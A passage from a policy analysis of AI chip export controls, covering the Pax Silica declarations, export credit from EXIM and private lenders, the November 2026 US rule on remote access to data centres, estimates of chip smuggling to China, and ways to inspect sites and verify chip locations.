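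Qatar became the eighth signatory and the Emirates the ninth (Hudson Institute, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Later counts also vary. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, for a total of 26.

The AI Opportunity Statement, the Pax Silica text with the most signatories, has the least to do with restrictions. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that its signatories committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. They also agreed to explore exporting packages of AI technology together and to widen access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Joint exports would give governments an obvious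 occasion to agree on export terms, but so far they have promised only to explore the idea.

India, Qatar and the Emirates joined the seven original countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important places in the chip supply chain, did not sign. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would sign the following week. There seems to have been no announcement that they did.

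### What the signatories have promised

On enforcement, the governments that signed the first declaration said only that they "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". This wording is from the copy that Japan published with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The word "respective" leaves each government with its own rules, so a country that requires no licence to export AI servers could sign without introducing one.

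NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a stronger version of the declaration, which refers to "coordinating the enforcement" of policies against control by "countries or entities of concern". Neither phrase is in the Japanese or Lithuanian government copies of the *Pax Silica Declaration*. It is unclear which version came first, but the government copies are better evidence of what countries signed. Even the stronger version does not list controlled goods, require customer checks or limit loans.

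The San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today reprinted in full, repeats the milder wording on enforcement and adds shared definitions of what governments should protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software and knowledge whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give those actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications and energy systems that AI supply chains depend on.

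These definitions could help governments draft common controls later, but they do little to determine which sales are allowed now. A chip that a government has licensed for export is not stolen or smuggled, and the signatories did not define a hostile actor. The US government could therefore keep approving H200 sales to Chinese companies without clearly breaching the text, and another signatory could do the same with a similar chip. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes the signatories as promising to work together against theft and smuggling. The declaration has no procedure for doing so and no penalty for a government that does nothing.

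China repeated its objection to exclusive groupings the day after the signing. But Pax Silica's texts do not forbid signatories from trading with China, so the group restricts outsiders less than that objection suggests.

### Working groups and money

The State Department has proposed five working groups to put the San Francisco Declaration into practice:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI in key sectors;
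- cooperation across the AI supply chain;
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security;
- the security and resilience of AI.

None of the groups has export licensing or state-backed credit as its stated subject. The supply-chain and security groups could address licensing terms, but lending terms would fit less easily because export credit agencies usually negotiate with one another through the OECD. The declaration sets no deadline for any group to meet or report.

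The money attached to Pax Silica is modest and uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and the semiconductor supply chain. That is a quarter of the price of the chips for the hypothetical 50-megawatt data centre. The department also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much Congress had provided or the department had spent.

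A second project, the Silicon Highway, would give up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The system would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, flag suspicious shipments and speed up trusted ones. Governments could reward exporters who meet common terms with faster customs clearance, though this would be worth less than waiving an American licence review. Applications closed on 20 August, and Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award by 17 November.

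When Pax Silica launched, NE Global expected early work to include coordinated export control policies. A year later, Pax Silica's texts still contain no common terms for licences or loans. Bean acknowledges complaints that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, but thinks it is better placed than similar groupings. Its list of governments is a useful start, but no case has yet required several of them to decide together about the same buyer, as creditors did for Ethiopia. The programme for exporting American AI packages could provide such a case if a foreign company supplied part of a package and that company's government had to license the part.

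## Does government-backed finance give enough leverage?

Governments that cannot bind one another can still try to influence a data centre directly by attaching conditions to loans. A buyer will accept the conditions if meeting them costs less than borrowing elsewhere. A state loan's leverage therefore depends on what banks, chip makers and other governments would offer the same buyer.

### The Export-Import Bank's AI programme

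EXIM launched its ExportAI Initiative, since renamed ExportSI, on 21 May 2026. In its launch statement, EXIM (2026) promised "potentially billions in financing" for American AI exports. Chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment qualify, as do data-labelling systems, AI models, security products and applications. Long-term support could help pay for a data centre abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026).

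The biggest change lets AI exports with more foreign parts qualify for EXIM's largest loans. EXIM exists to support American jobs, and under its ordinary policy a contract needs 85 per cent American content to qualify for the largest loan. Below that, support shrinks as the American share falls. That rule suits AI servers badly, because their main dies and most of their memory are made abroad. In December 2020 EXIM lowered the threshold to 51 per cent for AI, semiconductors and eight other fields, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026). Exporters below 51 per cent can still apply, but under EXIM's *SUB-51% U.S. CONTENT CRITERIA* they must meet at least one of seven further tests and explain how the sale will expand American employment.

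For products that the Commerce Department has designated, ExportSI goes further by letting EXIM count some foreign content towards the amount it can finance. In the example on EXIM's website, this adds more than $80 million, or about a third. Exporters also submit a simple statement instead of a detailed certification of content.

None of this loosens the rules on who may use the chips. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, who saw a description of the programme, reported that Commerce would have to license sensitive items such as Nvidia's advanced chips before EXIM could agree to finance them. The financing floor would require every lender to wait for a licence in the same way. But EXIM's web page mentions only Commerce's designation, which a package can receive before it has a buyer. Other governments could copy the licensing requirement more easily if EXIM published it.

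### How much EXIM can lend

The law allows EXIM to have up to $135 billion outstanding at once. At the end of September 2025 it had $34.8 billion outstanding, which left $100.2 billion unused. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* likewise gives a figure of more than $100 billion. In February 2026 EXIM approved a $10 billion loan for Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals, so the remainder is probably nearer $90 billion.

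EXIM is unlikely to lend that much soon. In fiscal year 2025, it approved $8.7 billion for exports of every kind. At that pace, it would need about ten years to use up the remainder, even if no borrower repaid anything.

A legal limit on defaults also makes very large AI loans risky for EXIM. If its default rate reaches 2 per cent, it has to stop approving new financing until the rate falls. The rate was 1.023 per cent in September 2025. On an exposure of $34.8 billion, about $340 million more in defaults would bring EXIM to the limit. That equals two missed annual repayments on an $850 million loan for the hypothetical Malaysian data centre. A Senate bill, S. 5254, would exclude up to $50 billion of support for strategic fields, including AI, from the calculation, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

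EXIM may have to stop approving loans at the end of this month. Its charter expires on 31 December 2026, and Congress had not renewed it as of 1 December, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). Senators Kevin Cramer and Mark Warner want to extend the charter to 2036. The published text of their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Export-Import Bank Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), changes only dates and would leave the lending cap at $135 billion, although Kumaresan (2026), in *Congress Eyes $205 Billion Export-Import Bank Expansion*, relayed a Financial Times report that the bill would raise the cap to $205 billion. A House draft would keep the $135 billion cap and extend the charter to 2031.

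A lapse in EXIM's charter could do lasting damage. The charter lapsed for five months in 2015, and the bank then lacked enough board members to approve large loans until 2019. Its inspector general concluded that the episode had hurt the bank's reputation with users and its ability to find new deals.

EXIM has done little AI lending so far. The Congressional Research Service lists one data-centre approval under the current administration, a $66 million guarantee for American exports to Côte d'Ivoire. That sum would buy 1,650 B200s at the $40,000 a chip assumed for the Malaysian site, though the data centre may not use AI chips.

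### Other public lenders

A 2025 House proposal would have raised the lending cap of the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) from $60 billion to $250 billion, according to Devex. It would also have let the DFC invest in rich countries if the president certified that this served American interests. Congress renewed the agency that December. The DFC could attach conditions to a whole data centre, including any chips from other countries, because its purpose is not to sell American goods.

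Export credit agencies in Japan, South Korea, Britain and the rest of Europe can support data centres too. *Export credit agencies demystified* (2026), a guide from the Loan Market Association, a lenders' trade body, lists data centres among the areas where agencies are becoming more active. The sums must be modest compared with private investment, since all the world's agencies together provided $123 billion of medium- and long-term credit in 2025, including loans for cruise ships and nuclear plants.

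These agencies' loan agreements already contain much of what a security condition would need. The borrower usually has to follow rules on bribery, human rights and sanctions, and may have to supply information about the project and allow site visits. Some agencies also require the borrower to give them any better terms it gives another agency. A clause on reporting tenants would fit easily alongside these requirements.

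### Nvidia, banks and Gulf money

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a single campus that OpenAI plans in Ohio. *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026) reported that the guarantee would help OpenAI lease the eight-gigawatt site from the developer SB Energy. Nvidia's obligations depend on the campus being ready for service from 2028, according to *Nvidia financiará con US$105.000 millones centro de datos para OpenAI* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026). Nvidia's finance chief said in November that the obligations also apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

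| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EXIM approvals, fiscal year 2025 | $8.7 billion | All American exports |
| All export credit agencies, 2025 | $123 billion | Medium- and long-term credit for all goods |
| Borrowing in Asia-Pacific, January to 2 December 2026 | $36.9 billion | Data centres |
| Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI | Up to $105 billion | One campus in Ohio |

Nvidia may never have to pay out on its loan guarantees, but it could afford far more than EXIM usually lends. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Nvidia made a profit of $64.9 billion in its latest quarter. That is more than seven times EXIM's approvals for a whole year.

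In return for the guarantee, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the campus. Even a company with plenty of investors will accept restrictions if the credit support is large enough. But Nvidia used its leverage to secure chip sales, and nothing reported about the deal suggests it also asked for security conditions.

Gulf buyers can borrow from local banks. EnterpriseAM's *Oaktree-backed Pure DC lines up USD 1.9 bn financing framework* (2026) reports that in 2025 two Abu Dhabi banks backed a ten-year, $2.6 billion loan to Khazna, the data-centre company owned by G42. Yet rich buyers sometimes accept public credit. In July EXIM agreed a framework of up to $15 billion with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund for long-term financing of companies the fund owns. These companies presumably want cheaper or longer loans. EXIM could attach conditions, but if they were too demanding the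 companies could borrow elsewhere.

### What a state loan is worth to a buyer

A recent private loan gives a rough price for comparison. Zankore, an Indonesian company that plans to buy Nvidia chips and rent out their capacity, arranged to borrow $3.1 billion for five years. The interest rate is 3.3 percentage points above the benchmark for dollar loans, according to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny*.

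Suppose the Malaysian company could borrow $850 million on the same terms. Under the Arrangement, a state lender can charge as little as one point above the yield on government bonds. If that yield equals the private benchmark, the state loan is 2.3 points cheaper. With equal yearly repayments over five years, the company saves

$850 million × 0.023 × 3 = $59 million.

A fee of 3 per cent for the risk would take $25.5 million of this and leave about $33 million. The company would refuse any loan condition that cost more. In the earlier example, American chips would earn the company $300 million more than the best alternative, so the company would accept conditions costing almost that much to get a licence. On these assumptions, the licence has about nine times the leverage of the loan.

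By contrast, a buyer that cannot borrow privately at all would give up most of the project's expected profit to get a state loan, because it could not build the data centre without one. These buyers are most likely to be governments and companies in poorer countries, such as Côte d'Ivoire and El Salvador, and young computing companies without reliable tenants. EXIM tries to serve such customers because the law requires it to supplement private lenders, not compete with them.

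Some importing governments have wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for frontier training. About 44,000 B200s would match that and cost $1.8 billion. A state loan for 85 per cent of the price would be $1.5 billion, which is within EXIM's legal capacity but about 23 times its guarantee for Côte d'Ivoire. The scale of frontier training has also grown. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's Ohio campus could hold four million B200s, so a cluster of 44,000 would have about 1 per cent of its computing power.

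The buyers most dependent on public finance are therefore the least likely to train frontier models. Conditions on their loans would mainly govern data centres that run models or train smaller ones. Those conditions could still help prevent chip smuggling or stop a prohibited company from renting the capacity.

Companies like Zankore fall in between. They can borrow billions, but often only with help from a chip maker. In November Nvidia said it was carefully considering which companies to support, and the credit rating agency S&P has said it may downgrade Nvidia. If Nvidia supports fewer companies, those like Zankore will need state lenders more and accept more conditions from them.

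### How private lenders treat licence risk

Private lenders have their own reason to care about export licences, because a data centre without chips cannot repay its loan. *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a 2 December note by the law firm Dechert, advises lenders to examine how far a project depends on particular customers and American permissions. It also recommends setting conditions that the borrower must meet before receiving money, and giving lenders a right to information if the customers, owners or uses change. These protections matter throughout the loan, because the owner of a large data centre may need a new licence if it starts serving Chinese companies.

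*New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes a Singapore-based lawyer who says some lenders may make borrowers show an American licence before they can draw money to buy chips. Data-centre operators may in turn ask their customers to say who will use the capacity. If a borrower fails to get its licence, lenders may cancel a loan it has signed but not drawn.

Zankore's financing shows the effect of this caution, though the new rule is probably only one cause of the delay. Its lenders are asking whether it can legally import and use the chips, and weighing the chance that Washington will delay, refuse or withdraw a licence. The lead banks need clearance from BIS before they resume work, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money. But the banks had hoped to bring in other lenders by the end of October, before the new rule existed, and missed that date. Zankore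 and Nvidia also still have not settled the terms of Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity.

Lenders are also still active in the region. By 2 December 2026, Asia-Pacific borrowing for data centres that year was 45 per cent above the total for 2025. The French bank Natixis calculates that syndicated loans to South-East Asian data centres have totalled $48 billion since 2023, of which $3.6 billion went to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. A bank that avoided those projects could still lend to most of the market.

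Banks thus check some of the same things as a licensing office, at their own expense. But they do it to get repaid, so they have little reason to demand stricter security than the licence requires. A guarantee gives them less reason to check. If Nvidia promises to buy whatever capacity Zankore can't sell, the banks lose less when a tenant proves unlawful and has to leave. The same is true when an export credit agency guarantees a loan. A state that takes over the bank's risk should therefore also take over the checks on tenants.

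### Whether rules for private finance would help

Governments could extend the financing floor to chip makers and banks. A chip maker's guarantee for a large foreign data centre would then take effect only after the buyer had a licence and accepted the common security terms. This condition would be simple to write into a contract, since Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI already depends on several conditions.

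A rule on chip makers' guarantees would add little where the chips need an American licence, because BIS can put the same terms in the licence. It would matter more in countries where American chips need no licence, or if a chip maker in another exporting country began to offer guarantees. The rule would have to cover promises to rent capacity or support the resale value of chips, since Nvidia offers both as well as ordinary guarantees.

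Banks would be harder to bind. Five banks first underwrote Zankore's loan, and only Citigroup is American. The others are Dutch, French, Qatari and Singaporean. If the United States alone imposed the rule, borrowers could replace Citigroup with a foreign bank. Even a rule that every exporting government adopted might not cover banks in the Gulf or China.

Rules on credit don't affect buyers that pay cash, and the largest American cloud companies can pay for many of their foreign data centres themselves. The November 2026 rule also exempts these companies from its country-based licence requirement. Governments would have to change the licensing rules to gain any leverage over them.

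### When lenders compete on security

If state lenders agreed on financial limits but set no minimum security requirements, they could compete by weakening security terms, even if every lender kept to the limits. Suppose two agencies offer the Malaysian company the same loan, worth $33 million to it, but the first also requires inspections that cost the company $20 million. The company prefers the second offer. To match it, the first agency would have to cut its rate by about 0.8 percentage points. If the rate is already at the agreed minimum, the agency has to drop the inspections or lose the order.

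EXIM has little freedom to withhold support to get stricter conditions. Its charter requires it to be "fully competitive" with foreign agencies. It also bars EXIM from refusing support on "nonfinancial or noncommercial" grounds unless the president, after consulting Congress, decides that a refusal would serve the national interest. EXIM might therefore have no legal basis for insisting on stricter inspections than Commerce requires.

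If the licence requires the inspections, the company can't avoid them by changing lender, only by switching to a supplier whose government doesn't require them. The danger is greatest when that supplier also offers a loan from its own government, as could happen with Huawei's bid in Egypt. A poor buyer that seemed to depend on one lender would then have two, and the American side would be tempted to relax any checks the licence didn't require.

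## Can conditions be enforced after the chips are delivered?

A licensing office has the most power over a buyer before the chips leave the factory. Once the servers are running abroad, their owner could ship them on to a prohibited company or rent them to that company over the internet. American controls dealt mainly with shipments until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on renting.

### The worldwide control on data centres

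A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The same limit covers companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. As in the October 2023 rule, it also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

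In chips, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 333 B200s or 222 B300s. The hypothetical Malaysian data centre has 25,000 B200s, and its Chinese-owned tenant wanted 7,500 of them. That is more than 22 times the threshold. Without a licence, the owner could rent restricted companies only about 1.3 per cent of the site. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. A laboratory could adapt or run models on 333 B200s, but OpenAI's planned Ohio campus could hold about 12,000 times as many.

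BIS adds up the access that restricted companies receive at a site and at any "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. If an operator rented 200 B200s to one Chinese customer in Malaysia and 200 to another at a linked site in Indonesia, the total would be 14.4 million TPP, which is over the limit. Sites that are not linked count separately, so officials have to know how an operator's sites are networked as well as who rents them.

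The rule also covers indirect access. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is required when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. A Singaporean developer would therefore need a licence to rent the chips in its own name and hand the finished model to a Chinese client.

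The owner's duties continue after delivery. If the Malaysian company opens with local tenants and later rents 1,000 B200s to a Chinese tenant, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, although no chip has moved. The company needs permission even if it bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn recipients about this requirement, according to National Law Review (2026). Building American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

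Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and keep records of the answers. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the question. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, that is a warning sign the supplier has to resolve before shipping. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that a supplier without enough information knows of a violation.

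Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will decide case by case. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online retailer could rent thousands of chips to recommend shoes to foreign shoppers, provided the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS, but could not use them for a chatbot.

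### The requirement for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for shipments of these chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report lists the parties and their parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption does not cover the worldwide control. An American cloud company could fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

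When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it considers American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. A host government can therefore make licences easier to get by cooperating, much as it could under common minimum terms. But these criteria are too general to tell a government how much cooperation would be enough. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

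### Whether American law covers a rented chip

For most of two decades, BIS held that renting out computing power was outside its rules. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud company exports nothing because it ships no goods, software or technology to its customer.

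BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but the Senate has not passed its version, S. 3519. Opponents of the November rule can ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. The rule justifies the control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

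BIS's legal case is strongest for new shipments. The government has long required licences for goods because of what the recipient will do with them, and requiring one for a server bound for a data centre with Chinese tenants follows that practice. The case is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has received nothing since. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires such a data centre to get a licence without identifying the prohibition that the licence would lift. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", including the claim that an older control already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a site's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke that control to report themselves.

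BIS may not need to win the argument that the law covers the rental itself, because it can restrict new shipments either way. It has told existing data centres that they will "face future export restrictions" if they continue without a licence.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the rule a clearer basis, but its scope is unsettled. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the Senate text covers only rented hardware, so a Chinese company could still train a model through a managed service, in which the cloud provider supplies the software and runs the machines. The House text is much broader and seems to include ordinary online software, which could give BIS power over access to AI models such as Claude. IAPS recommends covering managed services and leaving out most other software. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the sponsors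 will have to reintroduce the bill. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills in the annual defence package, also has provisions on remote access and is closer to passing.

Other exporting governments would find this problem harder, since most allies can control services only when weapons of mass destruction are involved. Requiring the buyer to make a written promise about its tenants at the time of sale would largely avoid it. The promise would be a condition of the licence for the physical shipment, so nobody would have to decide whether renting out the chips is an export.

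### How many chips have reached China illegally

Estimates of the scale of smuggling vary by a factor of five or more, even within a single study. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed, puts the total smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power, and about three-quarters of what Washington had licensed for sale there by May 2026, if each approved chip matched the H200.

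Epoch AI made two calculations and combined them:

1. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege diversions of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for false or overstated allegations and then scales them up for smuggling that nobody detected, which gives a median of about 530,000.
2. The second starts with the grey market in China. It multiplies an estimated 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anything from about 200 to 12,000. After similar steps for 2025 and an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, the median is about 700,000.

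Much of the uncertainty in the first calculation comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that 10 to 80 per cent of diversion has been detected, with a median of about 25 per cent (a note in the same report gives the upper limit as 60). Halving the assumed rate doubles the result. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversions, and no court has yet ruled on either.

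| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates support one another less than they seem to. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the CNAS figure in its own estimate, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for its second calculation. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 listings in Chinese online marketplaces and warned that the sellers' claims about stock were probably unreliable.

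Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found far smaller amounts in documents that name specific chips. It identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China over three years, and at least 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and institutes in six months. These are minimum figures because C4ADS counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly.

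None of this includes rented chips. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be using about 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. If both figures are roughly right, controls on shipments alone would miss about half of the compute that Chinese companies get through smuggling and remote rental.

### Prosecutions and inspections

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment over chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. They state explicitly in the indictment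 that $510 million of servers reached China, and suggest that at least half of the total did. Other cases are much smaller, such as one against the company Hao Global, which involved 1,776 H100s and led to a plea deal.

Prosecution is slow. BIS blocked Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the public heard of the case. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between a former Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

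Several bills would strengthen enforcement. One would extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, and another would let BIS employ up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service at any one time (IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*). The Senate has also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Employees often know where servers went long before investigators do, so rewards this large could bring in more information than a few extra officials would find.

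A small inspection team can still catch a large diversion if it gets into the building. Suppose inspectors have the supplier's list of serial numbers and ask to see n chips chosen at random. If a share f of the chips has gone, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, inspectors who check 60 have a 95 per cent chance of discovering it, whether the site is supposed to hold 5,000 chips or 25,000. If 1 per cent are missing, they would have to check about 300 to have the same chance.

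The Megaspeed case shows how easy it might be to detect the largest shortfalls. The company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. If the other 50,000 were really missing, a random check of ten serial numbers from the import list would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors would have needed a complete import list, permission to enter the sites and a government willing to act on their findings.

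### What a location check can show

Software could do some of this checking remotely. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a way to track their location or monitor the inventory. Chip makers would also have to report credible evidence of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the annual defence package, but Congress had not passed the package as of early December.

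An industry group that included Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits (Eastland). An exporter could make similar software a condition of sale without waiting for a new law.

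One way to verify a location is to time a message. A trusted server near the data centre sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = 300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

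A reply within 1 millisecond therefore places the chip within 150 kilometres. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the limit falls to 100 kilometres if the whole route is fibre. The larger figure is safer for enforcement because it holds however the signal travels. Any time spent computing the signature or waiting in a network queue means the chip is closer than the calculation suggests.

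The server doesn't always need such a fast reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so that reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that a chip supposed to be there was not in China. A site in northern Thailand is much closer to the Chinese border and would need a tighter limit. Even a 1-millisecond limit could not always distinguish southern Malaysia from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait.

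A slow reply proves little because the network may be congested, and a chip that never replies may be broken, switched off or in storage, so officials should treat a failed check as a reason to inspect. A successful check is reliable only if the key stays secret, because any device with a copy could reply in the chip's place.

Timing cannot show who is renting the chip or what it is running. A B200 in Malaysia responds just as quickly whether its user is a laboratory in Beijing or a local bank. To enforce the November rule, officials need customer contracts, payment records and ownership data, and even these may not reveal that a tenant is acting for someone else. The exception for recommender systems is harder still to enforce, because chips used to rank products can be switched to training a chatbot the same day.

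Electricity records help detect missing chips but have similar limits. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A data centre with 25,000 B200s, at 2 kilowatts each, would draw 50 megawatts at full load. If it never drew more than 35 megawatts, as many as 7,500 chips might be gone, or the company might not have enough customers to keep them all busy.

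### Penalties an informal group could use

A group without a treaty has no court and can't fine a foreign company, but its members control things that a data-centre owner wants.

| Penalty | Who can impose it alone | Does it need the host state? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse further chips | A supplier or its licensing office | No | Weak if the buyer has finished expanding or can buy elsewhere |
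| Refuse parts, repairs and software updates | A supplier or its government | No | Also harms lawful tenants |
| End loan cover or withhold money not yet drawn | The lending agency | No | May hurt the bank more than the borrower |
| Demand early repayment | The lender, if the contract allows it | Often, to collect from an unwilling borrower | May cause a default |
| Publish the breach | Any participant with evidence | No, though host records may be needed as proof | A mistake could ruin an innocent company |
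| Inspect the site, seize chips or prosecute | No exporter | Yes | The host may want to protect its data-centre industry |

How well these penalties deter a breach depends on their size and the chance of detection. Suppose a prohibited tenant offers the Malaysian company $30 million more than any lawful tenant would pay (an invented figure). If exporters detect one breach in four, roughly the share of smuggling that Epoch AI thinks has come to light, a penalty has to cost the company more than $120 million to deter it.

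Refusing further chips could meet that test. If the company planned a second 50-megawatt site, losing American chips would cost it the $300 million advantage assumed earlier. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected loss would be $75 million. A company with no plans to expand would lose nothing from such a refusal, so exporters would have to rely on refusing it replacement parts and updates. A supplier can refuse on its own, but this is much less effective if a competitor supplies the company instead. Other exporters would therefore need to treat a breach like a refused licence and consult before they sold to the same buyer.

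Credit penalties are weaker for a buyer that can borrow elsewhere. In the earlier example, the company borrowed $800 million over five years. If a lender demanded repayment after two years, the company would owe $480 million. If it could refinance privately at a rate 2.3 percentage points higher, it would pay about $22 million in extra interest over the remaining three years, less than it gained from the prohibited tenant. If it couldn't refinance, the demand might bankrupt it, and the lender would share the loss. EXIM would be slow to call in such a loan, because a default of $480 million could push its default rate past the 2 per cent limit, and the law would then freeze the total of its outstanding loans, guarantees and insurance at the current level.

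Cancelling a loan guarantee because the borrower broke a promise about tenants would punish the bank it protects, which might not have known about the breach. Banks would charge more for loans whose guarantees could be cancelled this way. It would be better to keep the guarantee and write the tenant rules into the loan agreement, so that a breach would let the bank stop further payments to the borrower, raise the interest rate or, as a last resort, demand repayment.

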